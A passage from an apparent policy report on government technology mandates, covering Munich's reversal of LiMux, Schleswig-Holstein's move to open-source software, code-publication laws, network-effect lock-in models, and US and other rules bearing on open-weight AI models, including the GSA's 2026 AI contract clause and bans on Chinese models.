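The two sides also disagreed about the cost. In 2012 the mayor, Christian Ude, said that LiMux had saved more than €4 million in licence fees. A case study from Ubuntu, the version of Linux that LiMux was based on, put the cost of the whole project at €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading to Windows 7 and a new Microsoft Office. A Hewlett-Packard study for Microsoft put the move to Linux at about €60 million and staying with older Microsoft products at €17 million. Both studies come from parties with something to sell, and both compare actual spending with a choice the city did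 not make. Their figures for the Microsoft alternative range from €17 million to €34 million, depending on which versions the city would have bought.

Dieter Reiter succeeded Ude in 2014 and favoured a return to Windows. In February 2017 the council voted to prepare for the switch, and in November it approved a plan to put Windows 10 on 29,000 computers for €49.3 million, as part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's IT. Silicon UK reported that the two governing parties, the SPD and CSU, voted in favour, while opposition parties including the Greens and FDP voted against.

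Supporters of the return to Windows cited technical problems. Anne Hübner, an SPD councillor quoted in The Register's *Munich council* (2017), said that users were unhappy and that most of the software essential to public bodies ran only on Windows. She estimated that about half of the city's 800 or so programs did not run on Linux and that many others needed workarounds. The city had already moved its mail servers to Microsoft Exchange. According to CIO Dive, supporters also argued that a single operating system would be simpler to manage.

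The other explanation is political. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* attributes the reversal to Microsoft's lobbying and to Reiter's sympathy for the company. It notes that Microsoft opened a new headquarters in Munich in 2016 and that a Microsoft partner, Accenture, carried out the study that found departments struggling with Linux. This evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft's German headquarters was already just outside the city, and Accenture's ties to Microsoft are a reason to check its findings but do not show that they were wrong.

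The technical problems were probably real, since the city still needed Windows for hundreds of programs after 13 years. But those problems also existed under Ude, who continued the project, so the change of mayor explains the timing better than the software does. Cost is unlikely to have been the motive, because the €49.3 million for returning was more than four times the largest saving anyone had claimed for LiMux. In 2020, a new council coalition said it would prefer free software in future projects, without going back to LiMux.

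### Schleswig-Holstein tries again

Schleswig-Holstein's parliament decided in 2020 that the state should use open-source software. The following year its digital minister, Jan Philipp Albrecht, said Munich's main mistake had been to involve its employees too little. The state planned to replace Microsoft's products one at a time, beginning with the office programs and leaving Windows until last. According to Neowin, the original target was to have 25,000 computers running both LibreOffice and Linux by the end of 2026.

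| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The state begins moving email and calendars from Microsoft Exchange and Outlook to Open-Xchange and Thunderbird |
| Early October 2025 | The move to the new mail system is complete |
| October 2025 | Agencies remove most copies of Microsoft Office 2016 |
| December 2025 | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration use LibreOffice |
| August 2026 | The State Chancellery, the premier's office, begins replacing Windows computers with Linux ones |
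| September 2026 | More than 200 Chancellery staff have moved to Linux |

The state moved most of its office work off Microsoft's programs roughly on schedule, but it is far behind on replacing the operating system. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the Chancellery was running largely on Linux. About 200 staff there have switched, equivalent to less than 1% of the 25,000 computers in the original plan. The total may now be larger, since *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) refers to 60,000 computers.

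The email move caused the most trouble. Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter to parliament from Albrecht's successor, Dirk Schrödter, explains that the state copied everything across to spare staff from sorting old appointments by hand. This included more than nine million calendar entries, many with attachments. The supplier and the state's data centre had designed the database for lighter use. As it filled up in August and September 2025, scheduling a meeting became so slow that Schrödter called the delays unacceptable. Engineers reorganised the data over several evenings, and the state postponed moving some agencies, including parts of the police. Email kept working because it ran on a separate component.

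DigitalHub.SH's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz* reports that by the end, the state had moved 41,500 mailboxes and recorded more than 2,000 incidents, or about one for every 20 mailboxes. The figure does not show how serious the incidents were.

### Fifty-five exceptions and a disputed saving

The state also had to replace OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, which some agencies used to document complicated matters. Officials had known since at least December 2024 that the replacement lacked some functions. Agencies could apply to keep OneNote until the end of 2026 if they showed how they would stop using it. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025) records only 55 such licences, 10 for the interior ministry and 45 for police offices. The government told other users with complicated needs to move to specialist software.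 The waivers were better designed than the Pentagon's for Ada, because each had an end date and a plan for leaving OneNote. The low number may still understate the need for exceptions, as it did with Ada.

Schrödter's ministry says the state will save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, after spending €9 million in 2026 on conversion and further development. If so, the savings would cover the €9 million in about seven months. That estimate leaves out the state's earlier spending and the working time its staff lost. The sources also disagree on when the savings began: heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* dates the first €15 million to 2026, but Schrödter (2026), in *Open Source*, dates it to 2025. Schrödter says the state is reinvesting the money in open-source software and local expertise, so the €15 million is not a saving on the whole budget.

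Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, disputes the 80% figure. He accepts that the workplaces may have switched "on paper" but says far fewer employees can use the new programs properly. The remaining 20% still depended on specialist applications that needed Word or Excel, the same kind of obstacle Munich met. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported in October that 49% of state employees viewed the switch positively. That is a modest result a year after the mail system changed, although some of the other 51% may have been indifferent rather than opposed.

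Schleswig-Holstein removed Microsoft's office and mail programs before replacing Windows. Most staff therefore no longer depend on the products that tied them to the company, an important advance on what Munich achieved. Unlike Munich, the state has not yet had a change of political leadership after the disruption but while the savings were still open to dispute. Its next election is due in 2027.

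### Rules on what governments publish

An open-source purchasing rule determines which programs officials use, while a publication rule determines what happens to code the government has paid for. Suppose a ministry pays a contractor €500,000 for a system that handles building permits. Under a purchasing rule, the ministry might have to run the system on Linux and do without Word. Under a publication rule, it could run the system on Windows but would have to release the code, so that another ministry or a small town could use it without paying for the same work again.

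The US Federal Source Code Policy of August 2016 was mainly a rule of this second type. In a three-year pilot, OMB told agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom code as open source each year. Agencies also had to share custom code with one another, list it in public inventories and secure the necessary rights in their contracts. They could still buy commercial software, and they could withhold code for reasons such as national security or privacy. They could measure the 20% by lines of code, number of modules or cost. An agency could therefore meet the quota by publishing whatever was easiest to release, though OMB asked for the code most useful to others.

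Compliance was poor at the Pentagon, the agency that auditors examined most closely. In 2019 GAO found that the Department of Defense had released less than 10% of its custom code, although Congress had separately ordered it to take part in the pilot. Much military software is sensitive, so the department is probably not typical of the whole government. But it had also not set up a way to measure its performance, which makes poor management at least as likely an explanation as secrecy. The Pentagon had similarly failed to keep a complete list of its Ada projects three decades earlier.

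Congress required less in the SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024. Agencies must share their custom code with other federal agencies and publish basic information about it, with exceptions for classified code and some other sensitive software. They do not have to release the code to the public, which makes compliance easier because they need not worry as much about attackers reading it. But towns, companies and foreign governments cannot reuse code that is not released, and outsiders cannot check it for faults.

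A Swiss federal law on digital government, in force since January 2024, requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless security or third-party rights prevent it. The law sets no quota, whereas an American agency could keep 80% of its code closed and still meet the target. The law also settled an old dispute that began when Switzerland's highest court released its own case-handling software. A private supplier objected that the state was competing with business, and lawyers disagreed about whether the court had the authority to do this. Federal bodies may now also offer support for published code, generally for a fee that covers their costs.

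The Swiss law has not been in force long enough to show how much other authorities will reuse the code. Publication alone doesn't guarantee reuse, because a town that downloads the permit system still has to install it, adapt it to local rules and fix it when something breaks. Publication rules are, however, much easier to follow and to reverse than purchasing rules. A ministry can comply without retraining clerks, and it can drop the policy later without moving 29,000 computers back. A similar rule for AI would require publication of models the state had paid to train, but would leave agencies free to use closed models.

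### Staff skills and maintenance

Open-source licences usually cost nothing, but somebody still has to run the software, repair it and help people use it. In Schleswig-Holstein the staff who guided colleagues through the change worked more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, about ten years of work for one full-time employee. That is cheap compared with €15 million in annual savings. The time that ordinary users lose matters more. If each person at the 25,000 computers in the original plan lost just one eight-hour day, and an hour of work cost €50, the loss would be:

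25,000 × 8 × €50 = €10 million

That is two thirds of the claimed annual saving. The loss would happen only once, while the licence saving recurs, so a careful migration can still pay off. If users lost a week each, the state would need more than three years of licence savings to make up for it.

Most of the main difficulties DigitalHub.SH lists for the state concern habits and organisation. Officials had built their own tools in Microsoft Office, such as Excel macros and small Access databases, and some offices ran entire procedures by email. These tools did not appear in any software catalogue, and often only the people who used them knew how they worked. Responsibility was split between central and local IT departments, the data centre and outside suppliers, and information did not always reach employees. Choosing LibreOffice did not solve these problems, and somebody still had to find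 the macros, decide which were still needed and rebuild those that were.

Earlier research by Nagle points the same way. He found that about a quarter of firms became measurably more productive by using open-source software, mainly those that already had the resources to make use of it. Firms that contributed code could gain up to twice as much as those that only used it, probably because contributing taught their staff how the software worked. Although Nagle studied firms, a ministry without programmers would probably resemble those that saw no measurable gain.

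In return, a government can change the software it uses. Schleswig-Holstein paid for an assistant in LibreOffice that helps authors make documents accessible to disabled people, and anyone who installs LibreOffice can now use it. After the calendar slowdowns, the state pressed Open-Xchange to speed up its database queries for all customers. The state still depended on the company's engineers to do the work, but with the source code it could have hired others.

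Schrödter wants governments to move money from licences into development and maintenance, and he is right that development and maintenance need a budget. Munich spent years paying for workarounds for programs that other companies had written for Windows. Those costs would have continued for as long as the suppliers had no reason to support Linux, and Munich was too small to give them one by itself.

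## Why did some mandates last while others were dropped?

This table applies the four tests of compliance, purpose, cost and side effects to thirteen of the rules described so far. Germany's document standard and the Swiss law on publishing code are too recent to judge.

| Rule | Compliance | Stated purpose | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 (completed) | Full | Achieved | A year of double running | Basis of the internet |
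| Ada, 1983–97 (dropped) | A third of key code | Fewer languages, unproven savings | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Resentment, good tools passed up |
| GOSIP, 1990–95 (dropped) | Bought, often unused | Missed | Unknown | Few |
| IPv6, since 2005 (in force) | Deadlines missed | Partly achieved | Two protocols to maintain | Few visible |
| Korean banking rules, late 1990s–2015 (repealed) | Nearly total | Doubtful | Extra software for every customer | One browser, shared flaws |
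| AES, since 2001 (in force) | Not measured | Achieved | $127 million for NIST | Worldwide adoption |
| FIPS 140, since the 1990s (in force) | High but slow | Partly achieved | Long waits, high test fees | Delayed fixes |
| Massachusetts ODF rule, 2005–07 (loosened) | Not measured | Safer archives, same supplier | Unknown | Microsoft opened its format |
| British ODF rule, from 2014 | Not measured | Unknown | Probably low | Few known |
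| French open-source instruction, from 2012 | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps more open-source coding |
| Munich's Linux project, 2004–17 (reversed) | Half to four fifths of computers | Partly achieved | Disputed, €23–60 million | Two systems side by side |
| Schleswig-Holstein, since 2020 (in force) | High for office programs, low for Linux | Partly achieved | €9 million in 2026 | Slow calendars, reusable improvements |
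| US code-release quota, 2016–19 (pilot) | Pentagon under half the target | Unknown | Unknown | Few known |

A rule's lifespan is a poor guide to its success. ARPA's order became unnecessary once every host had switched. The IPv6 orders have survived for 20 years partly because agencies lose little by missing the deadlines, and Korea kept its banking rules for well over a decade even though they tied customers to one browser. It matters more whether the required technology spread beyond the people the rule covered, because a technology that only the government uses depends on government money.

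### How a technology gets locked in

Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) is the usual account of network effects in economics. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) shows how a market with these effects develops over time. In his example, cars arrive all at once on an island where drivers may use either side of the road. At first drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side gets well ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone else joins it.

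In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyer arrive one at a time in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Early buyers follow their tastes. If many buyers who prefer A happen to come first, A improves so much that even those who would otherwise choose B pick A, and B never catches up.

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer use a simpler model. Each buyer gets a bonus of 1 from choosing their favourite technology, and each existing user adds a fixed amount to a technology's value. If that amount is 0.05, a lead of 20 users is worth 1 and cancels the bonus. Once the lead passes 20, every later buyer picks the leader.

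The winning technology need not be the better one, and it is hard to displace. Arthur compared policy in such markets to a razor's edge, because a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the winner.

### The share of users a rule covers

Suppose a government requires technology X and everyone outside the rule uses a rival, Y. A private user switches to X only if:

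```
q_X + b·s_X  >  q_Y + b·s_Y
```

Here *q* is the quality of each technology, *s* is the share of all users who have it, and *b* is the network effect, or how much a user values having the same technology as everyone else. If the rule covers 10% of users, X has a share of 0.1 and Y has 0.9, so X must be better by more than 0.8*b* to spread. If the rule covers 60%, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and X spreads even when it is worse by up to 0.2*b*. The last column assumes that *b* is €100 a year per user.

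| Share of users under the rule | Quality X needs in order to spread | If b is €100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 0.8b better | More than €80 better |
| 30% | More than 0.4b better | More than €40 better |
| 50% | Any improvement | Any improvement |
| 60% | Less than 0.2b worse | Less than €20 worse |

Ada's situation matched the 10% row. The National Research Council committee noted that the Pentagon was a dominant buyer of software when it designed the policy but only a large one by the mid-1990s. If the Pentagon's share of the market had fallen from 30% to 10%, the hurdle would have doubled without any change in Ada or C. Many outsiders never compared the two languages. In a 1994 survey of people who chose programming languages in industries outside defence, a third had not heard of Ada and only a fifth knew its characteristics.

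Korea matches the 60% row, though its government was nowhere near 60% of the country's online bankers. Its rules bound private banks, and through them nearly everyone who banked online. The model therefore depends on the share of users a rule covers, which can be far larger than the government's own share of the market. This wide coverage brought clumsy security programs to almost every customer, and those programs also influenced websites outside banking.

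The model also helps to explain what happens after repeal. X had to be less than €20 worse than Y to win, but once everyone uses X, a user leaves only if Y is better by more than b, which is €100 in the example. Korean banks went on requiring the programs after 2015, as the model would predict. But with 10% coverage, each agency gains by rejoining the majority as soon as it is free to, unless X is more than €80 better. The Pentagon moved towards C and C++ soon after 1997.

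The model assumes that all users are alike and consider only current market shares. In practice, people also guess what others will choose, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that such expectations can make lock-in more likely. The model's result also depends on how the market is defined. Ada was rare in American software as a whole but common in weapons software, where it lasted.

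People gain less from using the same technology as everyone else when they can convert between technologies, as they could between document formats once Microsoft Office supported ODF. For AI models this gain is probably small already, so private companies would choose models on quality and price whatever the government required of its agencies, and an open-weight mandate would be unlikely to lead them to adopt open-weight models.

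### Was the rival simply better?

The failure of GOSIP, the US rule requiring OSI network products, also fits the 10% row, but OSI had quality problems too. *The Battle Between Standards*, by Maathuis and Smit, compares what experts wrote about OSI and TCP/IP while buyers were choosing between them. Some OSI services, such as file transfer, had more features in their specifications. But the committees that designed OSI settled disputes by including everyone's preferred option, which left five versions of the part that carries data between computers. Suppliers then omitted different features to save money, so two OSI products might not work together. One trade journalist reported in 1987 that fully testing a single OSI product would take 100 million scenarios. Buyers also had to pay for each OSI standard, while anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free.

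Maathuis and Smit were testing a claim by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that markets often lock in a worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters, but count lock-in as a harmful mistake only if a better alternative existed and people knew about it when they chose. They reject the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David had presented as an inferior design that survived by accident. David replied to such critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000).

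On OSI, Maathuis and Smit sided mostly with Liebowitz and Margolis, concluding that TCP/IP won largely because it was the better product. Their figures support this. In 1989 TCP/IP carried 15% of multinational companies' network traffic and OSI 2%, so most of the traffic used neither and the business market was still open. But TCP/IP's quality is hard to separate from its existing popularity. Maathuis and Smit count the wide supply of TCP/IP experts as one of its advantages, and those experts existed because so many organisations already used it. NIST wrote in 1994 that the outcome might have been different if affordable OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched.

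Government rules did much to create Korea's dependence on one browser, which suggests that a rule can entrench a poor technology even if markets seldom do. The case therefore does not refute Liebowitz and Margolis, whose claim is about markets.

### When should a government step in?

A government that makes up 10% of a mature market may make up 60% of a new one. In the 1950s the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, when about a dozen designs were competing and there was hardly any civilian market. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, by the time a civilian industry emerged, it was already locked into that design, although the economist Robin Cowan found that experts considered it inferior to others. Early support can also turn out well. The US Department of Agriculture sponsored one method of pest control for a limited time, farmers kept using it after the sponsorship ended,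 and a later study judged it the best choice available.

Cabral and Kretschmer ask what a government should do if it does not know which of two technologies is better and can intervene only once. It learns something from watching what people buy. A government that cares mainly about present users should back the leading technology straight away, since most people already have it. A government that cares mainly about future users should wait until the leader is about to lock in, and then support the other technology until the lead is halved. In the example with a limit of 20 users, it would wait until the lead was 20 and direct the next ten purchases to the laggard, cutting the lead to ten. The leader will probably still win if it really is better, and buyers get another chance to find out if it isn't. In 1987, David had similarly advised governments to try to delay the market's commitment.

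For governments between these two extremes, the best policy may be to favour neither technology. Cabral and Kretschmer use mobile phones to illustrate the difficulty. Europe required a single standard for second-generation networks from early on, while the United States let companies compete. Europeans took up the phones faster and could use them in more places, but the gap later closed. Both main third-generation standards then used CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the United States.

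Cabral and Kretschmer advise a patient government to back the technology that is behind. NIST did roughly this with GOSIP, but it acted late and with a product that was not ready. Massachusetts also backed the technology that was behind when it chose ODF. But the advice assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies, and Microsoft could respond by changing its product and lobbying the state.

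How patient a government should be depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which would serve viewers for decades, with digital audio tape, which newer ways of storing sound were likely to overtake. An individual AI model is more like the tape, so a rule requiring a particular model would have little time for its benefits to outweigh its burdens. The choice between downloadable models and remote services may matter for much longer.

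### Maturity, upkeep and exceptions

Waiting also gives suppliers time to produce something usable. TCP/IP was ready before the ARPANET's deadline, while Ada's compilers and accessible programs for ODF were not ready when governments ordered their use. *Evolving Technologies and Standardization* (Cabral and Salant, 2007) argues that delay also preserves the incentive to do research, because once companies agree on a standard, each can benefit from the others' research and has less reason to pay for its own. The maturity of the technology looks like the most consistent difference between the mandates that went smoothly and those that ran into trouble, although missing software does not explain the slow US move to IPv6.

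Having several suppliers helps buyers only if the products work together. Many companies sold OSI equipment, but the options in the OSI standards undermined the compatibility that buyers wanted. Massachusetts decided to accept both ODF and Microsoft's format even though ODF had far more implementations. Ada's problem was a shrinking number of suppliers. Its compilers and tools sold for about $200 million a year, and mergers had left two dominant suppliers by 1996.

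A required technology that the market has not adopted needs continuing public money. The National Research Council committee warned that without such funding Ada would end up like Jovial, an older military language with very little support left. The committee proposed spending $15 million a year, with a tenth going to finding out what was stopping projects from complying and to collecting data on cost and defects, information the Pentagon had lacked from the start.

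TCP/IP had public money too. According to Maathuis and Smit, the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, announced in 1985 that any university using its money for an internet connection had to use TCP/IP. It then kept making its network faster, so universities benefited from complying. Public money alone did not make a mandate last, since European governments supported OSI until 1994 and the Pentagon spent heavily on Ada.

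The National Research Council committee thought a waiver process like the Pentagon's could work reasonably well where both programmers and managers understood software well enough to judge what made sense. Officials without that knowledge tended to fall back on a narrow reading of the rule. An advisory board had told the Pentagon in 1987 that it lacked proper careers for software specialists, and the committee heard that the problem persisted. Keller reported that contractors found waivers easy to get or did without them, whereas the committee found that managers were afraid to ask. In both accounts, the process gave the Pentagon little information about where Ada was a bad fit.

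Other policies can also weaken a mandate. Keller wrote that many companies took the Pentagon's separate instruction to buy commercial products wherever possible as permission to abandon Ada.

### Changing a rule that has gone wrong

NIST published a proposal to loosen GOSIP in September 1994, and the change was approved in May 1995. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, forwarded the proposal to a mailing list and urged readers to write in support because he expected opponents to write in too. The draft kept the technical specifications and changed only the section on who had to follow them. The draft also extended the standard from what agencies bought to what they used. Many network managers had exploited the gap between the two, according to a history quoted by Purvy (2022) in *GOSIP & compliance*. NIST withdrew the softened standard in 1998.

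Korea took more than a decade to drop its certificate rule, and by then banks and security companies had built their systems around it.

When a mandate is easy to revise, suppliers may expect the government to give way and so have less reason to adapt. Massachusetts changed its list of formats within two years, which spared agencies a conversion they had no budget for but also rewarded Microsoft's pressure. By then, though, Microsoft had already made its main concession.

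### What thirteen cases cannot settle

People write about rules that cause trouble, so the famous cases probably make mandates look worse than they are. In 2000 NIST withdrew 33 federal computing standards, some obsolete but still binding and others redundant because industry had its own standards. It had proposed withdrawing another nineteen two years earlier. Few of these 52 rules have been written about as much as the Ada mandate. *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*, the official list of withdrawn standards, includes a rule on ASCII, a code for representing letters and digits that became so common that nobody needed an order to use it. Rules like this may have worked, or may only have confirmed what the market was already doing. Nobody has counted how many fall into each group.

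Meek (1996), in *Too Soon, Too Late, Too Narrow, Too Wide, Too Shallow, Too Deep*, complained that there were plenty of anecdotes about why standards succeed or fail but that few general principles could be drawn from them. The table has the same weakness. Four of its thirteen rows lack any measure of compliance, and the causes tend to occur together. AES and the ARPANET order both had a usable design, public money and a government body that knew the subject, while GOSIP and the early Ada rule had immature products and weak enforcement. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

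Most of the cases also lack a controlled comparison of the kind Nagle attempted for France. The Ada rule might have provided one, because the three armed services applied it differently, but the Pentagon kept too few records for researchers to compare their results.

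## Does any government require open-weight models, and what law would a mandate meet?

As of December 2026, no country, US state or national agency appears to have a binding rule that its officials must use open-weight models. This is hard to prove, because a ministry or town could put such a rule in its own purchasing instructions without outsiders noticing. But even the governments that most favor open technology have gone no further than encouragement, rules written for ordinary software, or rules about what they publish.

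| Government | Closest rule or policy | What it asks of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal) | E-Government Act, as amended in 2024 | Normally buy open-source software ahead of closed software |
| India | Policy on open-source software, 2015 | Prefer open-source software, and make bidders justify leaving it out |
| France | Digital Republic Act, 2016 | Encourage free software and open formats |
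| Switzerland | Law on digital government, in force since 2024 | Publish the code they commission |
| European Union | Apply AI Strategy, 2025 | Favour European AI, especially open-source products (advice only) |
| China | Guidelines on large models in government, 2025 | Coordinate their use of models and avoid duplicate systems |
| Ukraine | Digital ministry policy, 2026 | Prefer models that run on the state's own infrastructure |
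| United States | AI Action Plan, 2025, and a security memorandum, 2026 | Consider open models alongside commercial ones |

Germany comes closest to requiring open-weight models. Its law uses the word *sollen* ("should"), which in German administrative law binds an authority except in unusual cases, so it amounts to a default mandate for open-source software. But the law identifies open-source software by its public source code and its licence, and weights are not source code in the usual sense. A model such as Llama 3.2, with its restrictive licence, would probably gain no priority. India's policy has the same gap because officials wrote it before governments had reason to think about weights.

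Government agencies have often chosen open-weight models without being required to. France's digital directorate built Albert, an assistant for civil servants, on open-weight models, and many Chinese local governments installed DeepSeek's models on their own servers in early 2025. A mandate would change little for these agencies, as for Bulgaria's tax agency.

### Encouragement from Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed open-source and open-weight models. It proposed to help start-ups and academics obtain computing power and to promote open models among smaller businesses, but it let developers decide whether to release their weights and did not require agencies to use open models. In the same month the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, which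 carries out that order, exempts openly licensed models. The exemption makes open models slightly easier for agencies to choose but does not penalize agencies that choose closed ones.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed in June 2026, requires the military and the intelligence agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" AI from a range of suppliers. They had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The agencies may choose either commercial or open-source AI. The text never mentions open weights, and its requirement to adopt frontier models "without delay" favours closed ones wherever those are ahead.

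Another passage may do more for open weights. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can switch off or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An ordinary remote service fails that test, while an open-weight model on a Pentagon server automatically passes most of it. Because the requirement is functional, a closed model on the same server could do as well if the supplier cannot reach it. The requirement came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had shown officials the risk of depending on one supplier.

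The memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions for at most a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon's waivers for Ada had no such expiry date. Officials were also to write a classified annex, so the public may not see every resulting rule.

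Other signs of official interest are weak. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights or open-source software in its 24 pages. The omission may mean little, because the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete and the White House still had to produce a separate AI plan.

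In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee published a package of proposed amendments to the annual defence bill. One, from Representative Richard McCormick, would direct the Pentagon to brief the committee by March 15, 2027 on how it uses open-weight models, what further use it plans and how relevant it considers them to military work. McCormick's text notes that users can alter the models' parameters and run them on their own premises, which could suit secure settings. The amendment is *report language*, an instruction that accompanies a bill without becoming part of the law. Another amendment in the package asks for advice on when the Pentagon should require memory-safe programming languages in new programmes. Some members were therefore ready to consider a mandate on programming languages, but on AI models they first wanted to find out what the department was doing.

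### A contract clause that nearly shut open models out

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for agencies across the federal government, so its contract clauses apply to many of the companies that sell AI to the government. Its 2026 clause on language models mainly protects government data. The clause neither requires nor favors open weights, but early drafts nearly excluded them by accident.

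The problem was *flowdowns*, duties that a main contractor must write into its agreements with suppliers. GSA changed them substantially over seven months.

| Version | Effect on open models |
|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Banned AI components from foreign developers, open-source ones included |
| June 2026 draft | Gave model developers duties of their own, whether or not they handled government data |
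| In force since October 19, 2026 | Ties duties to government data, and treats fully open models better than open-weight ones |

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The law firm Jenner & Block's guide, *AI for GSA contractors*, quotes the draft's ban on any AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities, and warns that the ban covered open-source components from abroad. A contractor could not have used a Swiss or French model, even a fully open one.

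The June draft had four sets of flowdown duties, one each for the model's developer, the system's operator, the integrator and the service provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). Suppose a contractor builds a chat assistant for the Department of Labor around an open-weight model downloaded from a public website. Under the draft, the contractor would have had to bind the model's developer to the developer's duties. But the developer has no contract with the contractor or the government, and may not even know that the department uses its model. The contractor could not have complied, so it would have had to choose a closed model whose supplier was willing to accept those duties.

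Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, made this objection, arguing that the draft put the burden on publishers who might never receive government data (Will, 2026). Palantir, which supplies platforms that run other companies' models, did not want to answer for models it could not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Both companies had a point, since the draft could place the duties on either the publisher or the platform supplier, and neither could fulfil them. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), a trade group that had fought the Massachusetts document rule two decades earlier, asked GSA to exempt developers of open-weight models who host no service.

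GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Andrews had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a version of the clause whose requirements flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Someone who posts weights online and never sees an agency's files has no duties under it. The clause should not apply at all when an agency downloads a model without buying anything, because it covers only government purchases of AI.

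One disadvantage for open-weight models remains. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out three new definitions:

- A *fully open model* has its architecture, weights, code and training, validation and testing data available for public inspection.
- An *open-weight model* has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An *open-LLM component* is free and open-source software, available as source code under an open licence, that forms part of a language-model system.

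Contractors need not pass on the GSA clause's terms about origin, ownership and foreign control for fully open models or open-LLM components, but they must for models that are only open-weight. Almost all popular downloadable models are only open-weight, because developers rarely publish their training code and data. The Swiss Apertus models probably qualify as fully open. An American open-weight mandate would therefore push agencies towards the kind of open model that is subject to stricter terms in GSA contracts.

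A publisher that never touches government data is not a subcontractor under the clause, so it is unclear who would receive the foreign-control terms. The exemption for fully open models also covers only the terms a contractor must pass on. The main contractor is still responsible for the product and might not be allowed to use a foreign model, even a fully open one.

Other terms affect open and closed models differently. A contractor must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially worsens a model's bias, safeguards or performance. This protection matters more for a remote service, whose supplier can change the model overnight, than for a downloaded copy, which stays the same until somebody replaces it. The clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records of AI use that reveal how the government works. If the model runs on the agency's own machines, the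 developer never receives those records.

But contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to be accurate and objective. A company that downloaded somebody else's weights can configure the model and perhaps fine-tune it, but it did not design it. The government may also ask for documentation and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", and may assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter final version left less room for political pressure on suppliers than the drafts had.

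GSA issued the clause as a *deviation*, a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the treatment of open-weight models could still change.

### Bans on Chinese models

A US mandate would also be limited by laws restricting Chinese AI, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The main federal law is the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Pentagon can make exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

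The section contains much less about other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also widely used. In June 2026, Representative Don Bacon proposed an amendment, in the same package as McCormick's, that would have the Pentagon issue guidance on identifying "covered" AI companies and removing their products. The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill with sponsors from both parties, would have extended the approach to all federal agencies through a government list of AI from foreign adversaries. GSA's clause puts conditions on contractors instead of naming companies.

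Some state rules are narrower. Texas, New York and Virginia ordered DeepSeek off government devices in early 2025, mainly because the company's app sends users' data to China. A copy of the weights running on an American server sends nothing to DeepSeek unless somebody configures it to. A ban on the app protects data, and extending it to the model also guards against hidden flaws or political bias in the weights, so a law has to specify whether it covers the app or the model.

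Fine-tuning makes it even harder to say who developed a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had further trained to remove Chinese censorship. Most of the model's weights still came from DeepSeek's training. A contracting officer would have to decide whether DeepSeek "developed" such a model before buying a product based on it, and many products don't disclose which model they started from.

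If the US government combined an open-weight mandate with a broad ban on Chinese models, its agencies could choose only from open-weight models published by American, European and a few other developers. European governments without such a ban would have more models to choose from.

### Would a mandate break procurement law?

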